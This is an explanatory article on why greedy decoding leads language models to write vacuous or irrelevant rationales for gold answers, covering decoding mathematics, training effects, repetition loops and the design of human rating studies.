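# Greedy decoding and hallucinated justifications: why language models write explanations that do not support the gold answer

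## Rationales, gold answers and greedy decoding

A rationale is free text that explains why an answer to a question is correct. Since about 2021, researchers have used large language models, which generate text by predicting the next words, to write rationales in bulk. The researchers supply a question and its correct answer, and the model adds the explanation. The output is nearly always grammatical, but it often gives no reason for the answer. *SCOTT* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a paper on training small models with text from a large one, includes an example. The prompt asked whether someone with back pain would enjoy picking strawberries and gave the correct answer, no. The model wrote: "The back is a part of the body. The back is not a fruit." It then concluded that someone with back pain would not enjoy picking strawberries.

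Both statements are true and the conclusion is correct, but the fact that a back is not a fruit has no bearing on whether picking fruit hurts it. Strawberries grow close to the ground, so picking them means a lot of bending, which a person would probably have mentioned. Wang and colleagues generated the text with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next word. When they used contrastive decoding, which favours words that the correct answer makes more probable, the same model produced a sentence about the spine supporting the body.

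### How a model's probabilities become text

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary as a possible next token. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives a toy example with a vocabulary of four words. After "So long and thanks for", the scores are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that", which softmax turns into probabilities of .44, .33, .15 and .08. Decoding is the step that chooses one of these tokens. The program adds the chosen token to the text, the model computes new probabilities, and the loop repeats until the text ends.

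Greedy decoding always chooses the token with the highest probability, here "all". In symbols:

$$\hat{w}_t = \arg\max_{w \in V} P(w \mid w_{<t})$$

The chosen token at step *t* is the one, out of the whole vocabulary *V*, that is most probable after all the tokens before it. For rationales Wang and colleagues write the same rule with the context spelled out:

$$t_i^* = \arg\max \log P(t_i \mid p, q, a^*, t_{<i})$$

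Here *p* stands for the worked examples in the prompt, *q* for the question, *a\** for the gold answer (the answer the dataset records as correct) and *t* with the subscript *<i* for the rationale generated so far. The logarithm does not change which token is chosen. The model conditions on the gold answer at every step, but the rule does not require the gold answer to affect the choice.

Greedy decoding chooses each token without considering what could follow it. The lecture notes for Columbia University's *COMS 4705*, a course on natural language processing, describe it as a fast approximation to finding the most probable text as a whole, which would take an infeasible amount of computation. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a rationale of 30, there would be about 10^141 candidates to compare. Greedy decoding needs only one run of the model per token, but it can miss the most probable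 text. Suppose one opening token has probability .6 and its best continuation .3, while another opening has .4 and its best continuation .9. Greedy decoding chooses the first opening and produces a pair with probability .18, although the other pair has probability .36.

Greedy decoding also gives the same text every time for the same prompt, so anyone who gets the strawberry rationale should expect to get it again when they rerun the program. According to Columbia University's notes, this fails in large serving systems, where small numerical differences between runs can change which token has the highest probability.

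The alternative is sampling, which draws the next token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so "all" is chosen 44% of the time. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The program divides every score by the temperature before applying softmax. In Jurafsky and Martin's toy example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding. Temperatures above 1 make the probabilities more even. At 10, the probability of "all" falls to 0.27 and the four words are nearly equally likely.

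Sources differ on how common greedy decoding still is. Jurafsky and Martin say that people do not use it with large models in practice because the text comes out generic and often repetitive, while Columbia University's notes call it a common strategy and a nice default to try. Both can be right, since people also use it without meaning to. An older version of the documentation for Hugging Face's widely used *Transformers* library says that the library picks the most likely token unless a configuration file specifies otherwise. Some newer models come with explicit warnings. The documentation for Qwen3, part of Alibaba's Qwen family of open models, tells users not to use greedy decoding in "thinking mode", in which the model writes a reasoning trace (a long rationale) before the answer, and gives endless repetition as one reason. It recommends a temperature of 0.6.

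### From a question to training data

*Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations* (Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues, 2021) set the pattern that later work on the problem followed. Its prompt opens with the line "Let's explain classification decisions." and then gives 8 to 24 worked examples, each with a question, its gold answer, the word "why?" and an explanation. The prompt ends with a new question, its gold answer and another "why?". GPT-3, a model with about 175 billion parameters, then generated the missing explanation by greedy decoding. The model was not trained further for this task and was guided only by the examples in the prompt.

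One of the questions is about the state of a person's bladder immediately after peeing. The choices are "full", "empty", "filled", "stretchable" and "collapsed", and the gold answer is "empty". Given eight examples in its prompt, GPT-3 generated the explanation "After peeing, the bladder is empty."

Some gold answers are easier to dispute. Another item from the same dataset asks what people sometimes do when they find a good deal, and the gold answer is "fight each other". Wiegreffe and colleagues wrote the explanation themselves, about Black Friday shoppers and limited stock, and used it as a worked example. People and models that write rationales sometimes have to defend an answer they would not have picked.

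Wang and colleagues use the rationales as training data. The teacher model, which writes them, is GPT-NeoX. It has 20 billion parameters and was chosen because its weights are public and the method needs access to the probability of each token. The teacher writes a rationale for the gold answer to each training question. The student, a 3-billion-parameter model called T5-3b, then trains on these rationales and answers. Given only the question, it learns to produce the rationale before the answer, so that the rationale can affect the answer.

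The student won't have the gold answer when people use it, so it must learn to imitate the teacher's rationales without seeing the answer, even though the teacher saw it when writing them. Wang and colleagues argue that if those rationales have no connection to the answer, the student learns that rationales and answers are unrelated.

Researchers train small models on a large model's rationales for several reasons. *Symbolic Chain-of-Thought Distillation* (2023) found that small models did significantly better at their tasks after this training. Written rationales also let people read the reasons given for an answer and, if the student really uses its rationales, improve the answer by correcting them. Rationales written by people are expensive and not reliably good. For example, Wiegreffe and colleagues reproduce a crowdworker's explanation of why the result of applying for a job is "being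 employed", which reads in full "being employed applying for job".

People can write explanations that do support the gold answer. StrategyQA, a dataset from the research institute Ai2, contains 2,780 yes/no questions with short explanations written by people. One question is whether seedless cucumbers are a good crop for a gardener with entomophobia. The answer is yes, and the explanation is that cucumber plants need insects to pollinate them, seedless fruit requires no pollination, and entomophobia is a fear of insects. None of these facts is in the question, but all of them matter, and a reader with no prior opinion could work out the answer from them.

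The practice of showing the teacher the answer has continued since 2021. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) calls it a popular fix for questions on which a model never reaches the correct answer by itself. The paper calls a rationale answer-conditioned if the prompt includes the gold answer and asks the model to reach it, and answer-blind if the model writes it from the question alone. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) includes a prompt that gives a teacher the correct answer and asks it to repair a student's faulty reasoning. The prompt describes the answer as a checking hint, not evidence, and forbids the teacher to invent facts to justify it, because teachers do invent them.

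### Four ways for a rationale to fail

A rationale can be bad in four different ways, and a check that catches one can miss the other three. One made-up question, "Would a vegan order a cheese omelette?", can illustrate all four. Its gold answer is no.

A rationale is vacuous if it only restates the question as a statement with the answer filled in, as in "A vegan would not order a cheese omelette." GPT-3's remark about the bladder is a real example.

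A rationale can add something that does not support the answer. "An omelette cooks quickly in a hot pan" is true and is not in the question, but it does not help justify the answer. The strawberry rationale has the same fault. A rationale is grounded in the gold answer if its content gives a reason for that answer. The literature uses terms more loosely. In a pilot study of 100 rationales, Wang and colleagues used "vacuous" both for those that add nothing (42%) and for those that do not justify the answer (37%). Wiegreffe and colleagues separated the two by asking raters first whether an explanation contained anything new and, if it did, whether the new part was relevant to justifying the answer.

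A rationale can be grounded in the gold answer and still be false. "Vegans eat only raw food, and an omelette is cooked" would justify the answer if it were true, but it isn't. The word "hallucination" obscures this difference because it is used in two senses. The *SCOTT* paper uses it for text that the input does not ground, which includes the remark about the back and the fruit. *Teaching language models to reason consistently*, Amazon Science's plain-language account of the same work, uses it for spurious factual assertions, which excludes the remark because backs are not fruit.

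A correct final answer also does not show that the steps before it are sound. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) audits medical reasoning step by step, comparing a model before and after it trained on another model's reasoning traces. On the 784 questions that both versions answered correctly, 22.1% of the steps with a definite verdict were wrong before the training and 37.5% after it. Filtering traces by their final answer does not remove these errors.

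The last fault, unfaithfulness, does not show in the text. A rationale is unfaithful if the model's answer does not depend on it. "Eggs and cheese come from animals, and vegans eat nothing that does" is new, relevant and true, but it is unfaithful if the model would have answered "no" whatever rationale it had written. Researchers can test for this by altering the rationale and checking whether the answer changes. Wang and colleagues replaced half the tokens in their student models' rationales with random ones. The accuracy of a student trained on human explanations fell by as little as 1.1% on one dataset, so its answers there depended little on its rationales.

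This last fault is almost unavoidable for the teacher, because the prompt gives it the answer before it starts writing the rationale. Reasoning written to justify an answer fixed beforehand is called post-hoc rationalization. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) contrasts it with ordinary chain of thought, in which the answer emerges from the reasoning. The difference matters little to someone who wants a good explanation of a known answer, but it may matter a good deal for training. *One Student, Many Teachers* (2026) argues that a student picks up the habit of reasoning backwards from an answer, even though it has no answer to start from.

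A rationale can also both contain a false statement and fail to support the gold answer. Asked to explain why Sam Harris does not worship Shiva, Wang and colleagues' teacher model wrote, under greedy decoding, that he is a Hindu and that Shiva is a Hindu god, and concluded that he does not worship Shiva. The first statement is false, and together the two statements support the opposite answer. Fact-checking would have caught this rationale but not the one about strawberries.

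### The answer was in the prompt

Both founding studies put the gold answer in the prompt, so the poor explanations they found cannot be the result of the model getting the answer wrong. Wang and colleagues included the answer because they wanted training data for answers they already had. Wiegreffe and colleagues included it because, in pilot studies, they had found it hard to judge an explanation fairly when they disagreed with the answer. Earlier researchers had avoided this problem by rating explanations only for questions the model answered correctly, which may make explanations look better than they are.

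Wiegreffe and colleagues also tested GPT-3 without giving it the gold answers. It answered 50.8% of the commonsense questions correctly, where guessing gives 20%, and 46% of a second set, where guessing gives 33%. When it was given the gold answers, its explanations were rated about the same on most qualities, whether or not it had got the question right on its own.

A model given the gold answer "no" may still have learned nothing in training that connects back pain with strawberry fields. This surely happens for some questions, and no decoding rule can fix it. But for the strawberry question, the teacher produced the point about the spine with the same weights when the decoding rule changed. At least in that case, the model had the information for a better rationale, and greedy decoding didn't produce it.

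## Why the most probable text often fails to support the answer

In the strawberry example, the teacher model could have produced a sentence about the spine, but at some point another word was more probable than the one that sentence needed. Research on decoding suggests four explanations. Greedy decoding may miss a text that is more probable as a whole. The gold answer may have little influence on most of the words in a rationale. Training may lead a model to assign less probability to any one informative sentence than to a restatement of the question. Repetition may also make further repetition more probable. These four can act together, and the founding studies tested only the first two on rationales, neither thoroughly.

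### Search error

A search error is a failure to find the most probable text. In a rationale, the missed text may be the one that supports the answer. For the omelette question, suppose that "A vegan" has probability 0.5 as the opening and "Cheese" has 0.4. The best continuation of "A vegan" is "would not order it", with probability 0.4, while "Cheese" is followed by "comes from animals" with probability 0.9. Greedy decoding picks "A vegan" because it is the more probable opening, so it returns a vacuous rationale with a total probability of 0.20 and misses a grounded one with 0.36.

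A footnote by Wiegreffe and colleagues gives evidence against the idea that most poor rationales come about this way and could be improved by a more thorough search. For each question, they drew four random samples from GPT-3 and compared their probabilities with that of the greedy explanation. A sample was more probable for only seven of the 250 commonsense questions (2.8%) and nine of the 250 questions in the second set (3.6%), which asks whether one sentence follows from another.

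Four samples are a weak test, though. If each token in a 20-token rationale has probability 0.7, the whole rationale has a probability of about 0.0008, so four random samples would almost never include it. For many of these questions, a more probable text could exist that was not among the four samples.

Studies that search more thoroughly for probable text give better evidence. Beam search keeps several partial texts at each step and drops the least probable. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of decoding methods, reports that beam search consistently finds more probable text than greedy decoding but is prone to repetition. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) gave GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the opening of an invented news story about unicorns. Beam search repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over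 when it kept 32 partial texts, and ended the story immediately when it kept 64 or more.

Exact search, which always finds the most probable text, can do even worse than greedy decoding. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) reviews a machine translation experiment in which the most probable translation was empty for 51.8% of the inputs. Greedy decoding produced better translations because it failed to find the most probable text.

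Whether the empty text is the most probable depends on the task. *Searching for Search Errors in Neural Morphological Inflection* (Forster, Meister and Cotterell, 2021) studied models that produce inflected forms of words, such as past tenses. The empty text was almost never the most probable output, and greedy decoding often found the most probable one. Stories are more like translation. *MAP's not dead yet* (2023) used a version of GPT-2 trained to write story endings, and the most probable ending was empty for 28.71% of 1,571 stories. The empty ending had an average probability of only 4 or 5 in 10,000, but that can be higher than the probability of any other ending when the rest is spread over very many wordings. When the search covered only endings of a fixed length, the most probable ones were good, so high-probability text can be well written if degenerate outputs such as the empty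 text are ruled out.

Rationales are probably more constrained than stories but less constrained than word forms, since the question and answer limit what a rationale can contain but don't dictate its wording. The closest evidence on conversation is *Investigating Label Bias in Beam Search for Open-ended Text Generation* (2020), which attributes degenerate replies mainly to the model's probabilities and concludes that better search is unlikely to help. *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* (2025) found that newer models gave their greedy answers a higher probability than a reference solution, but this is weak evidence because it tested only a single puzzle about trains.

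*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) goes further and argues that maximizing probability is the wrong objective. Choosing the most probable text makes sense if exactly one text is right and every other text is equally wrong, whether it is gibberish or differs from the right one by a comma. But an answer can have many acceptable explanations. For example, a reader would accept any of dozens of sentences explaining why a vegan avoids a cheese omelette.

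### Weak influence of the gold answer

Wang and colleagues attribute the problem to words that are "fairly plausible even without the answer". Suppose the strawberry rationale could begin with "The back is a part of the body", which has probability 0.30 whether the answer in the prompt is "no" or "yes", or with "Picking them means bending down", which has probability 0.20 if the answer is "no" and 0.02 if it is "yes". The second opening is ten times as probable with the gold answer, "no", as with "yes". But greedy decoding compares only the two openings' probabilities given the gold answer, 0.30 and 0.20, so it chooses the first.

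The gold answer can still determine how the rationale ends. If the answer is "no", then "not" is very probable after "Thus, someone with back pain would", so the strawberry rationale reached the right conclusion. But the two sentences before the conclusion would have fitted "yes" just as well, which a reader who skims for the conclusion will not notice.

GPT-3 produced similar text. One commonsense question asks where there would be an auditorium with only a single person speaking, and the gold answer is "university campus". The most probable of GPT-3's five explanations says that an auditorium is a large room used for lectures and that a single person speaking is likely to be a lecture, but it doesn't mention a university. A less probable explanation links the lecture to a university by saying that auditoriums on university campuses often host lectures. Wiegreffe and colleagues chose this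 example from cases in which the most probable explanation had failed, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

Wang and colleagues tested their explanation indirectly. Contrastive decoding produced rationales that supported the answer more often, so the strawberry question was not an isolated case. The experiment does not show how many of the poor rationales came from generic words. A more direct test would be to replace the gold answer in the prompt with a wrong one and measure how much the probability of each word in finished greedy rationales changes. If the gold answer's weak influence is the cause, the probabilities of the words before the conclusion should change less in poor rationales than in good ones.

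The gold answer's weak influence on the text also cannot explain every failure. It explains text that wanders off topic well, but not a restatement that includes the answer. GPT-3's "After peeing, the bladder is empty" depends heavily on the gold answer, because the last word would probably have been different if the prompt had contained "full".

### Risk aversion

A model can restate any question, and the restatement is hardly ever false. The fact that would support the answer differs from question to question, and the model may not have learned which fact goes with which question. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) shows how ordinary training can then favour the safe option. The paper calls this risk aversion, but the effect comes from arithmetic and doesn't require the model to have any attitude to risk.

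Imagine *n* kinds of situation, all equally common in the training text. Each has its own correct next step, *a*₁ to *aₙ*. The training text takes the correct step with probability 1 − *p* and an easy step, *a*₀, with probability *p*. The easy step is the same in every situation. Now suppose the model cannot tell the situations apart. It has to use one set of probabilities, *q*₀ to *qₙ*, for all of them. Training minimizes the average loss, which is lower the more probability the model gives to the steps that the text actually takes:

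$$\ell = -p\log q_0 - \frac{1-p}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log q_i$$

The probabilities must add up to 1, so the model can raise one only by lowering another. At the minimum, no such exchange reduces the loss, which means that a small increase in any of the probabilities must be worth the same amount, μ:

$$\frac{p}{q_0} = \frac{1-p}{n\,q_i} = \mu$$

This gives *q*₀ = *p*/μ and *qᵢ* = (1 − *p*)/(*n*μ). Adding up all the probabilities gives 1/μ, so μ must be 1, and the result is:

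$$q_0 = p, \qquad q_i = \frac{1-p}{n}$$

If the easy step has probability *p* = 0.3 and the remaining 0.7 is split evenly among *n* = 5 confusable hard steps, each hard step has probability 0.14. Greedy decoding then always takes the easy step, even though the correct step appears 70% of the time in the training text. At *p* = 0.3, three confusable alternatives are enough for this to happen. At *p* = 0.1, it takes ten.

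A step here can be a whole phrase. The log-probability of a phrase is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, and training maximizes that sum. But greedy decoding chooses one token at a time. If all five hard phrases began with "Because", that word would have probability 0.7 and greedy decoding would choose it. It would then have to choose among five equally probable reasons, four of them wrong. The same gap in the model's knowledge could therefore produce a vacuous rationale or an irrelevant one, depending on how the phrases begin.

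Pipis and colleagues studied why reasoning models get stuck repeating themselves. They tested nine open models on problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest, generating 20 responses per problem at each of six temperatures. They counted a response as looping if it contained the same 30-gram (a run of 30 consecutive words or word pieces) at least 20 times. They used this strict threshold because, when they tried ten repeats of a 10-gram, nearly all the additional responses they inspected were false alarms, such as the harmless reuse of a mathematical expression.

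Every model looped under greedy decoding. OpenThinker3-1.5B, a small student model, looped in 30% of its responses, while its teacher, QwQ-32B, looped in 4%. A student that had learned its teacher's probabilities perfectly would loop about as rarely as the teacher, so Pipis and colleagues take the difference as a sign of errors in learning. The student also looped more on hard problems (51%) than on easy ones (13%), which is consistent with the proposition. Two models from Microsoft's Phi-4 family looped more on easy problems, because they solved more of those and often got stuck repeating that they would present the answer after finding it.

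One of the student's traces shows what risk aversion can look like. The problem is to find the probability that the last pair contains G after twelve letters are put into pairs and each pair is sorted alphabetically. The student repeated that the letters in each pair are in alphabetical order until it reached its length limit. Pipis and colleagues cut the trace just before the final loop and sampled 50 continuations from each model at a temperature of 0.7. According to GPT-5, which they used as the judge, 34 of the teacher's continuations and one of the student's contained an idea needed for the solution.

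At a temperature of 1, the student's count rose to 8, compared with the teacher's 32. The wider AIME results were similar: higher temperatures removed most of the loops, but the students still wrote longer responses than their teacher. This is probably because a higher temperature leaves the order of the probabilities unchanged, so it cannot single out the correct step from the steps the model confuses with it. In the example with five hard steps, even a temperature of 2 would raise the correct step's probability only from 14% to about 15%.

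Applying this argument about long mathematical traces to rationales of one or two sentences is an inference. It is supported by the fact that a vacuous rationale is the kind of easy step the proposition describes. GPT-3's explanations also improved when Wiegreffe and colleagues replaced the crowdworkers' explanations in the prompt with better ones, as we would expect if *p* reflects how often the examples restate the question.

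Other findings fit less well with the idea that difficulty leads to restatement. If it did, GPT-3's explanations should have been worse for the questions it had answered wrongly, but raters scored them about the same on most qualities. Choosing an answer and explaining a given one may be difficult in different ways, though. Pipis and colleagues also found that some instruction-tuned models, which developers train to follow requests without first writing a long trace, hardly looped. They suggest that reasoning traces give a model more restating and backtracking to imitate. If they are right, the amount of restatement in a student model's training rationales matters, because the student will learn restatement as an easy step.

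### Repetition that reinforces itself

Researchers noticed repetition in generated text long before reasoning models existed. Holtzman and colleagues had GPT-2 continue 5,000 passages from web pages for up to 200 tokens each. Under greedy decoding, 73.66% of the continuations ended with a phrase repeated at least three times, compared with 0.28% of human-written texts. They also found that each repetition of a phrase made the next more probable. This held for nearly all the phrases they tried, including random ones.

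Reasoning models show the same build-up. In two of the looping traces that Pipis and colleagues examined, the probability of the top token rose towards 1 once the loop began. They also trained a small model to find paths through graphs and made one training example in a thousand a pure loop. These examples were too rare to affect how the model's walks began, but once a walk started to loop, the model became almost certain to keep looping.

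A two-sentence rationale is too short for this effect to develop fully, but the effect may still have a weaker influence, because the question is already in the prompt and copying its wording is a form of repetition. The strawberry rationale also has a trace of repetition, since two consecutive sentences start with "The back is". Neither study measured this effect in explanations, and there is less evidence for it than for the other three causes.

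Holtzman and colleagues also make an argument that applies more directly to vacuous rationales. They calculated perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to the model, and found that greedy text scored 1.50 and human text 12.38. These scores correspond to typical probabilities per token of about 67% and 8%, respectively. People often choose words that a model would not predict, and Holtzman and colleagues suggest that this is because people avoid stating the obvious. A rationale has to be informative, so greedy decoding, which always picks the most predictable word, is poorly suited to writing one.

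They also doubted that larger models with the same training objective would solve the problem. That now looks too pessimistic about loops, since several instruction-tuned models rarely loop and larger reasoning models loop less than smaller ones. These results don't show whether the explanations have become more informative.

### Greedy and sampled text from newer models

A brief search in October 2026 found no study from 2025 or 2026 that compares greedy with sampled explanations from instruction-tuned models. The main evidence still comes from GPT-3, because newer comparisons measure other things. Raters found a single sampled explanation from GPT-3 acceptable less often than the greedy one.

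For models that do not write long traces, the decoding rule often makes little difference. *EVALOOOP* (2025) had 13 models alternate between writing code and summarizing it for up to ten rounds. They sustained an average of 6.38 rounds with greedy decoding and 6.37 with sampling. *Training-Free Prompt Selection for Efficient Reinforcement Learning With Partial Rollouts* (2026) found that Qwen2.5-Math's average accuracy on mathematics differed by at most 1.7 points between the two decoding rules. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill, a reasoning model, the gap was 12 to 18 points, because greedy decoding made it repeat itself endlessly.

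*Scrouting* (2026) reports a result that more closely resembles risk aversion. A model had to search a code repository and name the files that a programming task required. It named at least one file in 21.3% of cases with greedy decoding and in 71.8% with sampling. Recall among the answers it gave fell from 0.517 to 0.426 with sampling, but the model found the right files almost three times as often overall because it answered more often. If rationales behave the same way, a sampled rationale would be more likely to offer a reason, but that reason would be no more likely to be right.

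*Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026) is the study closest to commonsense explanation. People and models chose which of two hypotheses better explained an everyday situation, such as an actor at a Renaissance fair having to make something "seem like part of the act". Arthur compared the length of the models' traces with the time people took. For GPT-OSS-20B, the correlation was 0.41 with greedy decoding and 0.55 with sampling. But the sampled figure averages 25 runs, which would make it steadier in any case, and the length of a trace does not show whether it supports the answer.

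This evidence favours sampling at the developer's recommended temperature if the generator is a reasoning model. For an ordinary instruction-tuned model, it favours neither sampling nor greedy decoding, and a small blind comparison of the two on the questions that need rationales would be more informative than any of these studies.

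## Judging rationales with human raters

In a blind comparison of greedy and sampled rationales, raters read both kinds without knowing which decoding rule produced each. Most such studies ask whether a rationale is grammatical, adds new information and supports the answer. Wiegreffe and colleagues worded these questions carefully, and their raters' answers show that some are hard to answer consistently.

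### What raters see

The rater first sees the explanation alone, without the question it belongs to, and answers two questions:

- How factual is this statement? The rater can call it false, partly true or true, or say that it is impossible to judge without more information.
- Is this statement grammatical?

After the rater submits these answers, which are then final, the screen adds the question and the gold answer. Up to three more questions follow:

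- Does it provide "new facts, information or reasoning not stated in the question and answer"?
- Is the new information relevant to justifying the answer?
- Does the explanation contain too little, enough or too much information to justify the answer?

In a separate run, raters say whether the explanation is acceptable overall. The question about truth covers two qualities, whether a reader can judge the statement without more context and whether the statement is true, so there are seven qualities in total.

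Asking raters first whether a rationale is true keeps the gold answer from influencing their judgment. A rater who reads only "Sam Harris is a Hindu" can mark it false without considering whether it supports the gold answer.

Raters normally judge whether a rationale supports the answer only if they have first said that it adds new information. A rater who says that "A vegan would not order a cheese omelette" adds none never judges its support. The average support score therefore leaves out rationales that add nothing new. For SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, Wiegreffe and colleagues asked about support every time.

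Small changes in wording can affect what raters count as new information. Wang and colleagues asked whether the rationale gives new information "not expressed in the question". The answer isn't expressed in the question, so a rater who took this literally could count a rationale that only restates the answer as new information. Wiegreffe and colleagues' wording rules this out.

They also told raters to treat the gold answer as correct even if they disagreed with it, and hid the other choices to make this easier. In *Are Hard Examples also Harder to Explain?*, Saha, Hase and colleagues (2022) instead asked the people who wrote explanations for comparison whether they agreed with the gold answer, and dropped the question if they didn't. This suits dataset cleaning, but it removes questions with doubtful gold answers, which a teacher model will still have to explain.

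The rationale can also change what a rater thinks of the answer. Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, collected 3,000 human ratings of how plausible answers were, on a scale from 1 to 5. When people read a GPT-4o rationale for a wrong answer, they rated the answer 0.45 to 0.47 points higher on average than people in an earlier study who saw no rationale. For gold answers, a supporting rationale lowered the rating by 0.26 points on one dataset and 0.44 on the other. Palta and colleagues suggest that people who read an argument that something obvious is "plausible" may conclude that it is only plausible. Researchers who need the rater's own opinion of the answer should therefore ask for it before showing the rationale.

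Wiegreffe and colleagues recruited raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and required them to pass an 18-question exam. In its first run, 17 candidates matched the researchers' own answers on 5 to 14 questions, and the researchers set the pass mark at the median, 11.

A full rating took about a minute and cost $0.25, so three ratings for each of 250 explanations cost $187.50 before fees. Choosing the better of two explanations took half as long and cost $0.12.

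Wiegreffe and colleagues discarded a rater's answers and had the items rated again if doing so substantially improved agreement. This catches careless raters, but it can also remove someone with a consistent minority view, and it makes the reported agreement look better. Mixing in test items with known answers would catch carelessness without these side effects.

### Combining votes and measuring agreement

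The rule for combining three raters' votes can change the result more than the choice of model does. Raters unanimously accepted 46.3% of GPT-3's greedy explanations for the commonsense questions, but 77.9% received at least two of the three votes. For the sentence pairs, the figures were 31.5% and 51.0%. Requiring unanimity suits someone who wants only rationales that nobody objects to. Averaging the votes is better for comparing two methods, because it preserves the difference between one vote and none.

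Raw agreement between raters is misleading because people who answer at random also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa for two raters and Fleiss' kappa for three or more correct for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here *P*ₒ is the share of pairs of votes on the same item that agree, and *P*ₑ is the share expected by chance. Suppose three raters judge whether ten rationales support their answers. They are unanimous on six and split two to one on four, and half of the 30 votes are "yes". A unanimous item counts as 1 and a split one as 1/3, because only one of its three pairs agrees. *P*ₒ is therefore (6 + 4/3)/10, or 0.73. With half the votes "yes", *P*ₑ is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, and kappa is 0.47. Krippendorff's alpha, which Wiegreffe and colleagues report, gives nearly the same result for complete yes/no data and also handles missing votes and graded scales. For both measures,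 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

Kappa becomes unreliable when nearly every vote is the same. If three raters all call nine of ten rationales grammatical and split two to one in favour of the tenth, 93% of the pairs agree. But chance agreement is 94%, so kappa is −0.03. This is why alpha for the grammaticality of GPT-3's commonsense explanations was −0.01, although raters called nearly all of them grammatical. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three annotators had a kappa of 0.14 despite 97% exact agreement. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), another legal study, reports kappa alongside raw agreement and Gwet's AC2, which is less sensitive to this problem. Anyone who publishes ratings of grammaticality should do the same.

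The low agreement on new information is more worrying, because lopsided votes do not explain it. For GPT-3's commonsense explanations, about 55% of the votes were "yes" and alpha was 0.09. By the formula above, two raters agreed about 55% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance. For the sentence pairs, alpha was −0.01. Raters could hardly agree on which explanations were vacuous, even though Wiegreffe and colleagues had tried three or four versions of the questions to improve agreement.

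The worked example in the instructions suggests why. The explanation given for why a lantern that isn't for sale is probably in a house is that people keep furniture, such as lanterns, at home for personal use. This counts as new under the instructions partly because it introduces the idea that lanterns are furniture. By that standard, almost any noun can add something new, and another reader could reasonably call the explanation a restatement. For training data, it would be clearer to ask whether the rationale contains a fact that someone who didn't know the answer could use to work it out.

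A single agreement figure for all the questions can hide such problems. Alpha for the same explanations was 0.38 when pooled over all seven qualities, but the seven separate values average only 0.24. Pooling raises the figure because everyone votes "yes" on grammar while votes vary on novelty, so differences between the questions look like agreement between raters. Nested questions, which raters answer only if they said "yes" to an earlier one, make agreement even harder to measure. *Rubrik's Cube* (2025), which proposes a rubric for explanations, notes that standard agreement measures often suit nested data poorly. For example, if only one of three raters says an explanation adds new information, only that rater judges support, so there is no second judgment to compare.

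More raters can make up for low agreement if the disagreement is random. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) points out that alpha describes how well individual readers agree, while a study that averages votes depends on the reliability of the average. The Spearman–Brown formula estimates the reliability *R* for *k* raters from the reliability ρ of one, for which alpha is a rough substitute:

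$$R_k = \frac{k\rho}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

Agreement between raters (alpha) was 0.45 on whether GPT-3's commonsense explanations supported the answer, so the average of three raters' judgments has a reliability of about 0.71. Alpha was only 0.09 on whether the explanations added new information. For that question, averaging three raters gives a reliability of 0.23, and it would take 24 raters to reach 0.7. Rewriting the question would cost less than hiring that many raters.

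Expertise alone does not ensure that raters agree either. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026), experienced forecasters rated the rationales that accompanied predictions. Kappa averaged 0.24 across 850 pairs of raters who had at least 100 rationales in common, and merging the five-point scale into three points lowered it to 0.20. By contrast, two annotators in *PALMs* (2026) reached an average of 0.66. They knew the psychological theories the rationales were supposed to use, and their rubric described what earned a 3 or a 5. Their sample also mixed generic rationales with theory-based ones, which probably made the differences easier to see.

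Long reasoning traces are at least as hard to judge. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026) had two annotators label how models reached their conclusions in logic problems. The annotators' agreement (kappa) was 0.29 for reasoning models and 0.15 for other models, and a revised labelling scheme raised these to 0.48 and 0.19. In *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026), native speakers of eleven languages and an automated inspector judged the same 179 traces. Raters agreed on whether the final answer was correct but not on why the reasoning had failed. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) could not detect this kind of disagreement because its 500 human annotations came from ten people, no two of whom rated the same trace. Having two people rate even 50 of the traces would have given a rough estimate.

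### What raters thought of GPT-3's explanations

Wiegreffe and colleagues compared GPT-3's greedy explanations with ones that crowdworkers had written for existing datasets. The crowdworkers' explanations came from CoS-E and the more carefully made ECQA for commonsense questions, and from e-SNLI for sentence pairs. Three raters compared the two explanations for each of 250 questions per collection. GPT-3's prompt contained examples written by the crowdworkers in one round and by Wiegreffe and colleagues in the other.

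| Collection | Examples in the prompt | Preferred GPT-3 | Tie | Preferred crowdworker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoS-E | Crowdworkers' | 44.8% | 34.9% | 20.3% |
| CoS-E | Researchers' | 78.9% | 13.9% | 7.2% |
| ECQA | Crowdworkers' | 34.4% | 12.9% | 52.7% |
| ECQA | Researchers' | 45.7% | 9.7% | 44.5% |
| e-SNLI | Crowdworkers' | 24.8% | 11.6% | 63.6% |
| e-SNLI | Researchers' | 40.7% | 9.7% | 49.6% |

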